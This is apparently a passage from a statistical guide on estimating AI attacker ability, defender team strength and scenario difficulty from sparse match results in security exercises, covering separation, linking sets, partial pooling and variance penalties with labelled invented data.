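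The assumption about the teams is defensible if the organisers drew lots to decide which teams would meet A. The two groups then differ only by chance, and 0.82 is the likely size of that difference. With 30 teams in each group, the likely difference would fall to 0.26. The assumption is much harder to defend if teams chose their opponents, if the organisers matched strong attackers with strong teams, or if the groups came from different regional competitions. Drawing lots for teams does not address the difficulty of S1, which the organisers may have built to be easy.

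Exam analysts can make the assumption explicit by group anchoring, which fixes the averages of separate groups at the same value. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested it with simulations and with 13 raters' marks for 75 high-school musical performances. With group anchoring, estimates for the students agreed with those from a fully connected design about as well as estimates from partly connected designs did, especially in larger samples. Estimates of the raters' severity were less stable, so estimates for teams in matches may be too, because the teams correspond to the raters.

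Nesting can also cause problems when only a few members of a group are unusual. Hombo, Donoghue and Thayer (2001), in *A Simulation Study of the Effect of Rater Designs on Ability Estimation*, found that ability estimates were biased for examinees with the most extreme raters. Spiral designs, which rotate the raters, were surprisingly robust. An attacker that meets only the strongest teams is in the same position as an examinee with the harshest raters.

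### Connected but separated

The 18 invented matches are connected, but maximum likelihood still can't estimate all the effects. Consider the following absurdly large values, with μ at 0:

- Attackers: A 50, B 1, C −1
- Teams: D4 20, D6 100, all others 0
- Scenarios: S1 −10, S2 0, S3 10

They give these logits for the 18 matches:

| Team (invented data) | Attacker A | Attacker B | Attacker C |
|---|---|---|---|
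| D1 | 60 | 1 | −11 |
| D2 | 50 | −9 | 9 |
| D3 | 40 | 11 | −1 |
| D4 | 40 | −29 | −21 |
| D5 | 50 | 11 | −11 |
| D6 | −60 | −99 | −91 |

With these values, every success in the data has a positive logit and every failure has a negative one. This is separation, a pattern of results that some combination of effects predicts perfectly. The probability of getting exactly the observed results is 0.53. It rises to 0.78 if all the effects are doubled and to 0.99 if they are multiplied by five. Because scaling up all the effects always makes the results more probable, the likelihood has no maximum at finite values. Software typically stops searching at some point and reports very large effects with even larger standard errors.

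Only D6 has an extreme overall success rate, but other effects become extreme as the extreme cases are set aside in turn. D6 stopped every attacker. Without D6's matches, A won all its remaining matches. Without A's matches as well, D4 never lost, every match on S1 was a success and every match on S3 was a failure. That leaves two matches, both on S2, in which B beat D1 and C lost to D3. The values of 100, 50, 20, 10 and 1 follow this order.

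Linacre describes the two-factor version, which he calls a Guttman split. In his example, two people solve three of four items and two people solve one. No person or item has a perfect or zero score, but the stronger pair solved both of the easier items and the weaker pair failed both of the harder ones. If we raise the stronger pair's ability and the harder items' difficulty by the same amount, only the predictions for those eight results change. They all improve, however large the increase, so the data show which pair is better but not by how much.

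A split can be hard to notice. Linacre took ten years to find one in a set of Olympic skating marks that he and others had analysed many times. The five best performances had received only 58s and 59s on a scale up to 60, and none of the other 75 had a mark above 58. The symptom was that the program needed more than 700 rounds of calculation, compared with about 20 for most data sets.

The distance between two competitors can't be measured without upsets. If A always beats teams that B never beats, A's advantage could be 3 logits or 30. Schedules with many one-sided matches are therefore more likely to produce separation, and close matches are more useful. Organisers can check connection before an event by running made-up results through the program, as Winsteps suggests. They can check for separation only once they have real results, so it helps to begin the analysis while there is still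 time to add matches. If it's too late, partial pooling can keep the estimates finite, as the next section explains.

### Learning and the order of matches

A team that has defended a network against one attacker may defend better against the next. Suppose that every team meets attacker A first, B second and C third, and that each match adds 0.5 logits to the team's strength. The teams are then 1 logit stronger when they face C than when they faced A, so A's true advantage of 2.4 logits over C appears as 3.4. Because each attacker always comes in the same position, no later analysis can separate the attacker's ability from the effect of match order.

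The 18 invented matches can be arranged to avoid this.

| Team (invented schedule) | First match | Second match | Third match |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | A on S1 | B on S2 | C on S3 |
| D2 | B on S3 | C on S1 | A on S2 |
| D3 | C on S2 | A on S3 | B on S1 |
| D4 | A on S1 | C on S2 | B on S3 |
| D5 | C on S3 | B on S1 | A on S2 |
| D6 | B on S2 | A on S3 | C on S1 |

Each attacker and each scenario now appears in each position twice. The six teams also use all six orders of the attackers, so each attacker follows each of the others equally often. The scenario orders are less balanced, because S2 always comes right after S1 unless S1 is last. If practice on S1 especially helped with S2, this schedule wouldn't remove that effect.

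With the order balanced, the analyst can add a term for learning:

logit P(attacker succeeds) = μ + θ − δ − β − λ(t − 2)

Here t is 1, 2 or 3 for a team's first, second or third match, and λ is the number of logits that a team gains from each match. If λ is 0.5, the attacker's logit is 0.5 higher than usual in the first match and 0.5 lower in the third. A negative λ would mean that teams get worse, perhaps from fatigue. The term is exact only if all teams improve at the same steady rate, which is unlikely, but three matches per team are far too few to estimate a separate rate for each. Even a single rate raises the count of free numbers from 10 to 11.

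Attackers can change during an event too. If operators improve an agent's prompts overnight, the altered version needs its own overlap with the rest of the schedule. Changes too gradual to divide into versions need a different model. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* lets a rater's severity in one period depend on its value in the previous period, and its authors expected the most benefit with sparse data. A similar model could track a team's strength over a long season, but three matches would be too few.

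### Linking sets

When there are too many attackers and teams for a full schedule, a linking set can keep the schedule connected. In examinations, a linking set is a small set of performances that all raters mark on top of their usual work. The equivalent for matches would be a reference attacker that every team faces in a common scenario.

The rater studies generally favour such sets. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways of assigning raters. When only some examinees had two or more raters, standard errors were smallest if all the raters marked the same linking set. Giving every examinee two raters was better still, and in that case it made little difference whether a rater shared many examinees with two other raters or one examinee with each of many other raters.

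Raters who share a common set of items can be compared directly, but they can also be linked in a chain. In *There’s More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each judged four pieces of music, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. This connects all the raters, but a comparison between two on opposite sides of the ring depends on dozens of others in between, and each step adds error.

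Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, tested common sets for a test of spoken English run by the Educational Testing Service. All the raters marked six benchmark tapes as well as the tapes assigned to them, and Myford then tried linking the raters through smaller selections of the six. Every selection was enough to put all raters and examinees on one scale, but the links were most stable with tapes of high-scoring speakers and least stable with tapes of low-scoring speakers.

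Studies disagree about how many links are needed, partly because they measure success differently. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated a sparse assessment and found that the size of the linking set hardly affected the estimates for examinees and tasks, but had more effect on those for raters. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, reported that the estimates from three, six and eight linking performances per rater correlated at 0.99 or above.

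Yeates and colleagues' own results, from a practical examination of 113 medical students, were less reassuring. Eight groups of examiners saw different students, but most examiners had also marked four videos of students. The researchers deleted some of the video marks, repeated the analysis, and compared the model's adjustments to students' scores with the adjustments based on all four videos. The median correlation was 0.93 with three videos, 0.85 with two and 0.52 with one. The single-video correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.91 depending on the video. This is a harder test than Wind and Jones's, because an adjustment contains only the correction for the examiners, whereas an ability estimate also reflects the student's performance.

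Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated pairs of tests to see how many raters and tasks they must share. With 100 examinees, ten raters, ten tasks and no missing marks, one common rater and two common tasks were enough when average ability differed by half a logit. With 80% of the marks missing, the tests needed about six common raters and tasks in total. With 1,000 examinees, 20 raters, five tasks and 90% of the marks missing, they needed about 12. When the common raters and tasks changed slightly between tests, one or two more were needed.

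Uto notes that tests can be connected only if they overlap in at least two of the three factors, and the same applies to matches. Suppose the organisers of the split schedule add a reference attacker, R, which meets all six teams on a new scenario, S0. All the teams become comparable, but A has still played only on S1, so its ability still cannot be separated from S1's difficulty. A and at least one of B and C must also play on S0.

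The link also needs enough matches to be useful. If R has an even chance against each team, one match per team estimates the difference between the two groups' averages with a standard error of about 1.6 logits, by the usual large-sample approximation. If the organisers had drawn lots, assuming equal averages would give an error of 0.82 logits with the spread assumed above, and R would have to play each team four times to match that. A reference attacker that nearly always wins or nearly always loses would need many more matches, because its results would hardly differ between strong and weak teams.

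Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, found the same trade-off in simulated examinations, where they knew the students' true scores. When the examiners at two schools were equally strict on average, adjusting scores through linking videos barely improved accuracy or reduced it. When the schools differed greatly, adjustment reduced the error by up to 71%. In those simulations the school with the better students also had the stricter examiners, so the average marks looked alike. A national final at which the best attackers meet the best teams could hide a difference between groups in the same way. Links are therefore most valuable when organisers have reason to think the groups differ.

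The comparison with raters has limits. A recording stays the same however many people mark it, but a reference attacker reacts to each team, and even a frozen version will behave differently from one match to the next. An examiner can watch another video in a few minutes without changing the student's performance, whereas another match takes up a team's time and the team may learn from it. The medical examiners also gave each performance a mark between 6 and 27, while a match scored as a success or a failure provides much less information. Three or four links per rater may be plenty in an examination, but the same number of reference matches per team would probably be too few.

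## How does partial pooling steady an estimate based on one or two matches?

Team D6 kept out all three attackers in the invented data, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of its strength is infinite. Three matches are too few to justify that conclusion. Partial pooling gives a finite estimate by combining D6's results with the distribution of strengths among teams.

The documentation for Stan, a program that fits Bayesian models, compares partial pooling with two simpler approaches. The table applies all three to D6 against an average attacker in an average scenario, with the standard deviation among teams, τ, assumed to be 1 logit.

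| Approach | Assumption about the teams | D6's strength (invented data) | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | Their strengths are unrelated | Infinite | 0 |
| Complete pooling | They are all equally strong | 0 | 0.50 |
| Partial pooling | They differ, but come from one distribution | 0.88 | 0.29 |

Partial pooling becomes no pooling when the spread among teams is infinite, and complete pooling when it is zero. Without pooling, a team with one match always gets an infinite estimate, positive or negative, and a team with two matches gets a finite one only if it wins one and loses one.

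### The weight of a team's own results

Partial pooling averages two sources, the team's own record and the group, in proportion to their information. Information in this sense is the reciprocal of a variance, so a precise source has more of it. A match that the attacker wins with probability p carries information p(1 − p) about the team's strength in logits. At even odds that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible value. A team's own n matches therefore carry information of about n/4, and an estimate from them alone has a variance of about 4/n. The distribution of teams contributes information of 1/τ². The share of the total that comes from the team's own matches is

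weight = (n/4) / (n/4 + 1/τ²) = τ² / (τ² + 4/n)

The rest of the weight goes to the group average. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the same formula for any kind of measurement, with the measurement's variance in place of 4/n. The group average has the same effect as adding 4/τ² matches with average results, which is four matches when τ is 1 logit.

The next section explains how to find τ from the data. A smaller τ would pull estimates more strongly towards the average. With τ = 1, the formula gives the weights below. The last three columns show the average squared error in a team's estimated strength under each approach, assuming each match is a measurement with variance 4.

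| Matches per team | Weight on own results | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Partial pooling steadies a team's estimate mainly by keeping it close to the average, but the estimate can still be imprecise. After one match, the typical error is 0.89 logits, only slightly lower than the 1 logit from ignoring the results and giving every team the same estimate. With fewer than four matches per team, giving every team the same estimate is more accurate than judging each on its own record, and partial pooling is more accurate than either.

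Partial pooling has less advantage over separate estimates as data accumulate. In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), a forecasting model that pooled related series improved most on separate models when the training data were shortest. This happens because pooling moves a group's estimate further towards the overall estimate when the group's own estimate is less certain, as Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) explain in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*.

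Pooling can also be too strong. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, predicted the results of 79 combinations of an AI system and a benchmark, using between 0 and 31 observed outcomes for each. Their prior counted as two extra observations and gave an average squared prediction error of 0.200. The error was 0.208 with a prior equal to half an observation, 0.209 with eight and 0.229 with 32. Two may not be the best value for other data, because they tuned the method on the same data they tested it on. Benchmarks also have no opponent who differs from one trial to the next. But a prior equal to 32 observations was clearly too strong for predictions based on at most 31 real ones.

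### The exact answer for D6

The weight formula can't be applied directly to D6, because 0.43 times infinity is still infinity. The exact calculation avoids the problem by never computing the infinite estimate. With all other effects held at zero, D6 repels an attacker with probability 1/(1 + e^−δ). Under a normal distribution of strengths, the logarithm of the combined probability of the strength and the three results is, apart from a constant,

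−3 ln(1 + e^−δ) − δ²/(2τ²)

The first term rises as D6 gets stronger, but by less and less. The second falls at an increasing rate as δ moves away from the average. The total is highest where the two slopes cancel:

δ = 3τ² / (1 + e^δ)

With τ = 1, the right-hand side is the number of successes expected from the three attackers. It is 1.5 if δ is 0, which is too high for the two sides to be equal, and 0.81 if δ is 1, which is too low. The sides are equal when δ is 0.88. This value is the posterior mode, the most probable strength given the results. The 95% interval runs roughly from −0.6 to 2.5, so an average attacker's chance of success against D6 could be anywhere between 65% and 8%. D6 is probably better than average, but the data don't rule out that it is worse.

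By the same equation, an undefeated team's estimate rises slowly, from 0.40 after one match to 0.67 after two, 1.29 after six and 1.97 after 16.

Attacker A won 5 of 6 matches, which gives a finite logit of 1.61, so both the approximate and exact pooled estimates can be calculated if attackers are also random effects with a standard deviation of 1. The approximate weight for six matches is 0.60, which gives an estimate of 0.60 × 1.61 = 0.97. The exact equation, θ = 5 − 6/(1 + e^−θ), gives 0.83. The approximation is too high because it assumes that every match carries information of 0.25, which is right only at even odds. At a success rate of 5/6, a match carries 5/36, or 0.14, because a win that was almost certain provides little information about ability. The average information between the pooled and unpooled estimates is about 0.18 per match, and using that figure in the weight gives the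 exact answer.

Replacing the logit of the success rate with four times the difference between that rate and one half makes the approximation much better. This is the tangent to the logit curve at even odds. For A it gives 4 × (5/6 − 1/2) = 1.33. For D6, which repelled everyone and so has an infinite logit, it gives 4 × (1 − 1/2) = 2. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.80 and 0.86, close to the exact 0.83 and 0.88.

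### What the other matches add

The example so far has assumed that D6's opponents are all average. In a crossed model, the analyst estimates the opponents and D6 together. The table gives the jointly most probable values based on all 18 invented matches, with all three groups treated as random and each standard deviation set at 1. The estimate of the constant μ is 0.03.

| Factor (invented data) | Pooled estimates in logits |
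|---|---|
| Attacker ability θ | A 0.88, B −0.01, C −0.87 |
| Team strength δ | D1 −0.33, D2 −0.29, D3 −0.29, D4 0.30, D5 −0.28, D6 0.89 |
| Scenario difficulty β | S1 −0.88, S2 0.01, S3 0.87 |

Maximum likelihood has no finite estimate for these same matches because of separation. D6 hardly moves from its earlier value of 0.88 because the balanced schedule gave it a fair mix of opponents. A's estimate rises a little, from 0.83 to 0.88, because its matches ranged from easy to hard, which brings its overall success rate closer to one half than if every match had been of average difficulty.

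The benefit of crossing is easier to see when a new attacker has played only once. Suppose a fourth attacker, E, plays one match in an average scenario, and assume for now that the estimated team strengths are correct.

| E's only match (invented) | Estimate of E's ability |
|---|---|
| Beats D6 | 0.58 |
| Beats D1 | 0.34 |
| Loses to D1 | −0.47 |
| Loses to D6 | −0.24 |

A win over D6 raises E's estimated ability more than a win over D1, and a loss to D6 lowers it less, because the two defenders' matches against other attackers indicate that D6 is stronger. A table of success rates would record only 1/1 or 0/1, whichever defender E faced.

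A full fit also estimates the team strengths, so a win for E lowers the estimate for D6 as well as raising E's. The model divides the adjustment between them roughly in proportion to the variance of each estimate before the match. E starts with a variance of 1 and D6 has a variance of about 0.6 after its three matches, so E's estimate moves more. Against a team with 50 matches, nearly all the adjustment would go to E's estimate.

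A schedule can produce useful estimates this way even though no attacker meets any team twice. Suppose ten attackers each play 30 teams once, so every attacker has 30 matches and every team has ten. If the standard deviations are 1 and the schedule is balanced, the weight on an attacker's own results is about 0.88 and the weight on a team's is about 0.71. To predict how one attacker will do against one team, the analyst combines the attacker's 30 matches with the team's ten, 39 different matches in all, and adds the evidence from the event about the scenario.

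None of this much improves the estimate of the pairing effect, the part of a result specific to one attacker facing one team. The attacker's other 29 matches are against different teams, and the team's other nine are against different attackers. Those matches help to predict the result of this pairing, but only the one match between the two gives direct evidence of a departure from that prediction. If pairing effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the weight on that match is at most 0.25/(0.25 + 4), or 0.06. A second match raises that limit to 0.11. The estimated pairing effect therefore stays very near zero whatever the result, and its uncertainty falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 logits after one match. So an event with one match per pairing can rank attackers and teams, but it can't show that A has a special weakness against D6.

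### Batting averages

In the best-known test of shrinkage, Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, took 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their batting averages (their success rates at bat) for the rest of it. Most players batted a few hundred more times, so their later averages were a reasonably reliable check on the predictions.

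One set of predictions repeated each player's average so far. The other moved all 18 averages towards their common mean, giving each player's own record a weight of 0.209. On the transformed scale that Efron and Morris used, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the pooled ones. The pooled prediction was closer than the raw average for 15 of the 18 players.

The batters' weight of 0.209 after 45 attempts is almost the same as the 0.20 that a team gets after one match, because professional batters are very alike. Their estimated standard deviation, converted to logits, is only about 0.17, compared with the 1 logit assumed for teams, so most of the early differences between batters were luck. How far to shrink an estimate depends on the size of the luck compared with the real differences, not on the number of observations alone.

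Efron and Morris had deliberately included one exceptional hitter, Roberto Clemente. His early average was .400, the pooled prediction was .290, and he hit .346 for the rest of the season. The pooled prediction was .056 too low and the raw average .054 too high, but the errors were this close only because Clemente had been lucky in April. A simulation in *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression* replayed a similar, partly artificial data set 1,000 times, with 90 attempts per player and the true averages known. All 1,000 pooled estimates for Clemente were below his true .346, and his typical error was .077 with pooling and .049 without. Pooling still reduced the total squared error over all 18 players from .0384 to .0235, and it did worse for only four of them, the two best and the two worst.

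Shrinkage greatly reduces the effect of luck, but it biases estimates towards the average. The bias is small for ordinary members of a group and large for unusual ones. Charles Stein and Willard James proved that using their formula to shrink four or more estimates towards the estimates' mean lowers the expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. The proof assumes normally distributed measurements with a known, equal variance. A single success or failure doesn't meet those assumptions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gain for matches. The argument for pooling them depends on the distribution assumed for the group being roughly right.

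Some analysts dislike that dependence. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) says that evalstats, a statistical tool for small AI evaluations, doesn't use Bayesian methods because users find priors hard to set, some of the Bayesian intervals tested were wider than necessary, and the computation is heavier. These are fair points for a comparison with a few dozen results per system. But with one or two matches per team, the unpooled estimate is usually infinite, so analysts have to assume something about the group.

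### Could pooling hide an outstanding team?

Suppose D6's true strength is 3 logits, so that an average attacker succeeds against it only 5% of the time. D6 would then repel three average attackers in about 86% of events. Even in those events, its pooled estimate would be 0.88, the highest possible from three such matches, and the 95% interval would not include 3. Like Clemente's, the estimate would be too low every time.

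Partial pooling is still reasonable because such teams are rare. In a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, about one team in 740 is that strong, so nearly all perfect records over three matches belong to teams that are good but not exceptional. If an organiser uses 0.88 as the strength of every undefeated team, the errors roughly cancel over many events. The estimate is too low for an exceptional team, but three matches are not enough to identify one.

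Pooling can also change the order of the teams, which competitors may find harder to accept. A team with a perfect record from one match gets an estimate of 0.40, below the 0.83 for a team that has won five out of six. Efron and Morris found the same effect in rates of toxoplasmosis infection in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest rate had 29% more cases than expected, but with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and pooling reduced the excess to 3.5%. The second-highest city had an excess of 21% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and pooling reduced it only to 19%, which put that city well ahead of the first. The new order is more believable, but a league table based on it needs some explaining.

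One remedy is to limit how far pooling may move an estimate. In *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*'s version of the calculation, keeping Clemente's average from moving more than one standard deviation of the luck in it changes his prediction from .294 to .334 and gives up about 10% of the overall gain. However, the limit doesn't help with D6, whose unpooled estimate is infinite and would still be infinite after moving by one standard deviation.

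Another is to replace the normal distribution with one that has heavier tails, which makes extreme members less surprising. bibat's software tutorial *Modelling at-bats in baseball using the generalised Pareto distribution* argues that there is no reason to expect professional players' abilities to follow a bell curve, because these players are the upper tail of a much larger population of people who play the sport. The same is true of teams that have qualified for a national final.

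Heavier tails make little difference to an estimate based on few matches. A common heavy-tailed choice is a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, here with a scale of 1 logit. For a team that wins 16 matches out of 16, it raises the estimate from 1.97 to 2.65. For D6, with three wins out of three, the estimate is 0.84, slightly lower than before, because this distribution is also more concentrated near its centre. Six teams are far too few to show how heavy the tails should be, so the analyst has to choose, and the estimate for the best team will depend on that choice. With one or two matches per team, heavier tails hardly seem worth using.

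### Students and professionals

Partial pooling treats the teams as exchangeable. *Hierarchical Models* defines this to mean that the joint distribution of their strengths doesn't depend on how the teams are numbered. So swapping the names D1 and D6 before the event would not have changed anyone's expectations. Exchangeable teams can differ greatly in strength. The assumption is only that nobody knows in advance which ones are strong.

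If D1 to D3 are student teams and D4 to D6 are professional security staff, somebody knows, or can at least guess, which defenders are stronger. Pulling all six towards one average would then make the students look too strong and the professionals too weak. The baseball example also depends on which other players each player is pooled with. A fan knew that Clemente had been among the best hitters for years and wouldn't have grouped him with 17 ordinary ones.

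A covariate for team type avoids this by moving each estimate towards the average for its type. Suppose professionals average 1 logit above the overall mean and students 1 logit below it, with a standard deviation of 1 within each type. D6 won all three of its matches, so its estimate would be 1.53 if it is a professional team and 0.29 if it is a student team, compared with 0.88 if its type is unknown.

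Adding a covariate for team type uses some of the information in the data, because the difference between the types must also be estimated. With three teams of each type and three matches per team, the standard error of that difference is about 1.25 logits, even if attacker ability and scenario difficulty are known exactly. A true difference of 2 logits could easily be estimated as 0.5 or 3.5. Each further covariate adds another uncertain estimate, and with six teams it would be easy to find one that happens to explain D6's success. It is therefore sensible to include only one or two covariates that everyone agreed on before the event.

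Two teams with identical results would also get different estimates because one consists of students. That is reasonable for forecasting their next results, but an unfair way to award a prize.

### The most dangerous attacker

Bias towards the average matters more with attackers, because it can make an exceptionally capable AI system look safer than it is. Shrinking A's ability from 1.61 to 0.83 lowers its estimated chance of beating an average team from 83% to 70%. Squared error treats overestimates and underestimates as equally bad, but underestimating an attacker is much worse for a safety assessor.

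A fixed effect for each attacker avoids the problem. The model still partially pools the teams and scenarios but estimates A's ability from A's own results. This makes the estimate less stable. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for A's chance against an average team runs from 37% to 98%, compared with about 40% to 91% with pooling. The estimate is again infinite for an attacker that wins all its matches, which will happen often after one or two matches.

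Fixed effects also produce false alarms when there are many attackers. If a laboratory tests 20 equally good variants of an agent in three even matches each, the chance that at least one wins all three is 93%, and on average 2.5 of them will. Without pooling, the model would estimate infinite ability for each of those winners. Gelman and colleagues recommend multilevel models for this kind of search through many estimates. The classical correction widens every interval and leaves the estimates where they are, while partial pooling moves the estimates closer together. In Gelman and colleagues' example of a programme for premature babies at eight sites, ordinary intervals showed an effect at seven sites and classically corrected ones at five.

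An assessor can also keep the pooling but base the safety decision on the probability that the attacker exceeds some dangerous level, since the attacker's most probable ability is a poor basis for that decision. Suppose the dangerous level is an 80% success rate against an average team. With pooling, the probability that A exceeds it is about 22%, which may well be enough to delay a release. If every ability had been equally plausible beforehand, the probability would be 67%. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that A belongs with B and C, and six matches are too few to test that assumption.

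## How is the spread among teams estimated from a handful of them?

The pooled estimates so far used an assumed standard deviation among teams, τ, of 1 logit. In practice nobody knows τ, and it has a large effect on the estimates because it determines how much weight a team's own results get. The table shows the same calculation for D6, which repelled all three of its attackers, with other values of τ. Every opponent and scenario is still treated as average.

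| Assumed τ | Weight on three matches | D6's strength (invented data) | Average attacker's chance against D6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 0.15 |

The same three matches can therefore make D6 look slightly better than average or very hard to beat.

Six teams are too few to estimate τ precisely. Even if we knew all six strengths exactly and their standard deviation was 1, the 95% interval for τ in the population they came from would run from 0.62 to 2.45. With 20 teams it would run from 0.76 to 1.46. In practice we have to estimate the strengths too, and an estimate from three matches has an error variance of about 4/3, which is larger than the variance of 1 between teams in this example.

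### Why the estimate is often zero

To estimate τ by maximum likelihood, a program averages the likelihood over all the strengths the teams might have. For the invented data, the estimate is zero because the teams differ slightly less than they would by luck alone. The number of attackers' successes per team (2, 2, 2, 1, 2 and 0) has a variance of 0.70, while the number of heads in three tosses of a fair coin has a variance of 0.75.

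The calculation can be done exactly if all attackers and scenarios are average and an average team has an even chance. Teams differ in their probability of repelling an attacker, and v is the variance of that probability across the population. It is 0 when τ is 0, and 0.014, 0.043 and 0.099 when τ is 0.5, 1 and 2. A randomly chosen team repels all three attackers with probability 1/8 + 3v/2. Any particular mixed record, such as two losses followed by a win, has probability 1/8 − v/2. D6 repelled everyone and the other five teams have mixed records, so

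P(all 18 results) = (1/8 + 3v/2) × (1/8 − v/2)⁵

A small increase in v from 0 raises the first factor by a proportion of 12v and lowers each of the other five by 4v, or 20v altogether, so the results are most probable when v is 0.

The 18 results are most probable at τ = 0, but they aren't much less probable at values up to 1. Compared with τ = 0, they are 0.88 times as probable at τ = 0.5, 0.59 times at τ = 1 and 0.18 times at τ = 2. If we include the attacker and scenario effects assumed earlier, the maximum is still at zero and these figures become 0.97, 0.80 and 0.33.

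In the simplified model, the estimate of τ is zero whenever at most one of the six teams has the same result against all three attackers. This happens in 53% of events if the teams are equal and in 27% if τ is 1. An estimate of zero is only about twice as likely when the teams are equal, so it is very weak evidence that they are. A single result can also change the estimate a lot. If A had also failed against D4, D4 would have been the second team with the same result against all three attackers, and the estimate would have been 0.75 instead of zero.

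Gelman (2011) makes the same point about zero estimates in general. Usually the data contain little information about the variance, and the analyst isn't confident that it is close to zero. In *Weakly Informative Prior for Point Estimation of Covariance Matrices in Hierarchical Models*, Chung, Gelman and colleagues (2015) simulated groups of ten measurements, with both the average and the response to a covariate varying between groups. With five groups, maximum likelihood gave a zero or otherwise degenerate estimate in 87% of 1,000 data sets when the true standard deviations were 0.25, and in 72% when they were 1. With ten groups, the proportion was still above 40%. A degenerate estimate in that model can also mean a perfect correlation between the two effects, so a model with a single τ should have the problem less often. But the simulated measurements were continuous, and each one was more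 informative than a match recorded as 1 or 0.

An analyst who accepts τ = 0 gets complete pooling. The model then estimates D6's strength as exactly 0, with no uncertainty, even though D6 has the best record in the event. It also treats repeated matches against one team as independent, which can make the standard errors of the attackers' effects too small. The lme4 package warns of a "singular fit" when it estimates a variance as zero, but that warning doesn't show that the teams are equally strong.

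### Penalties that move the estimate off zero

One way to rule out an estimate of τ = 0 is to add a penalty to the log-likelihood. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) recommends the logarithm of a gamma density with shape 2 and a rate close to zero. Apart from a constant, this amounts to adding ln τ, which falls without limit as τ approaches zero.

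The penalty places the estimate about one standard error from zero when the maximum-likelihood estimate is zero. To see why, suppose the log-likelihood falls away from zero like −τ²/(2s²), where s plays the part of a standard error. The penalised version is

ln τ − τ²/(2s²)

Its slope is 1/τ − τ/s², which is zero when τ = s, so the estimate equals s. The estimate is therefore large when the data allow a wide range of values for τ, and close to zero when they show clearly that the groups are alike. For the invented data, the simplified model gives a penalised estimate of about 1 logit, which happens to be the value assumed earlier. D6's estimated strength then rises from 0 to about 0.88.

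Chung and colleagues report that their default gave better estimates of parameters and standard errors than maximum likelihood or restricted maximum likelihood, which corrects for having to estimate the fixed effects. Its estimates were also close to the median from a full Bayesian analysis with a noninformative prior. As the number of groups grows, the penalty matters less and the estimates approach those from maximum likelihood. These results concern linear models, where the response is a measurement.

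Success-or-failure data can also produce infinite estimates, and adding ln τ does not prevent this. If every team plays only one match, and the average match is even, the probability of a success is one half whatever τ is. The log-likelihood is then flat, so adding ln τ to it makes the estimate infinite.

Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, designed a penalty for logistic models that prevents both problems. It has two parts:

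- For the fixed effects, it uses the logarithm of Jeffreys' prior, calculated as if the model had no random effects. This falls without limit as any fixed effect goes to infinity.
- For a single random effect, it uses −x²/2, where x = ln τ, as long as x is between −1 and 1. Outside that range it uses ½ − |x|, which falls more gently but still without limit in both directions.

The method multiplies both parts by 2√(p/n), where p is the number of fixed effects and n is the number of observations. This factor shrinks as n grows, so the method keeps the large-sample properties of maximum likelihood.

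With one constant and 18 matches, the factor is 2√(1/18), or 0.47. The simplified model for the invented data then gives τ of about 0.5, half the estimate from Chung and colleagues' penalty. D6's strength is about 0.3 under one penalty and 0.9 under the other, so with this few teams the choice of penalty changes the results substantially. Sterzinger and Kosmidis's version also pulls the estimate toward τ = 1, where the penalty is smallest. In an event with one match per team, the estimate would be exactly 1 logit and would come entirely from the penalty.

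Sterzinger and Kosmidis tested the method on data from an experiment about sea stars that attack coral. Crabs, shrimp, both or neither defended each piece of coral, and there were 80 observations in ten blocks of time. When one atypical observation was left out, the maximum-likelihood estimates of the fixed effects were infinite. Two optimisation routines both reported that they had finished, but they stopped at different estimates for undefended coral, 15.88 and 15.37 logits. The softly penalised estimate was 8.05 logits, with a standard error of 3.21.

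They then simulated 10,000 similar data sets. Maximum likelihood failed to converge or gave absurdly large estimates in 9.25% of them. The blme package combines a penalty on τ in the style of Chung and colleagues with priors on the fixed effects. It always gave finite estimates of the fixed effects but pulled them much too far towards zero, and its 95% intervals contained the true values too rarely. The softly penalised estimates had neither problem. The excessive pull came from the priors on the fixed effects, so it isn't an argument against penalising τ alone. However, blme also gave some extremely large estimates of τ despite the penalty.

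Those priors also made estimates depend on the choice of baseline. The effect of having both defenders, measured against a baseline of none, should differ only in sign from the effect of having none, measured against a baseline of both. With normal priors, blme gave −4.73 logits one way and 5.75 the other. In a comparison of attackers, the estimated gap between A and B could likewise depend on which was listed first. Softly penalised estimates don't have this problem, and neither do maximum likelihood estimates when they are finite.

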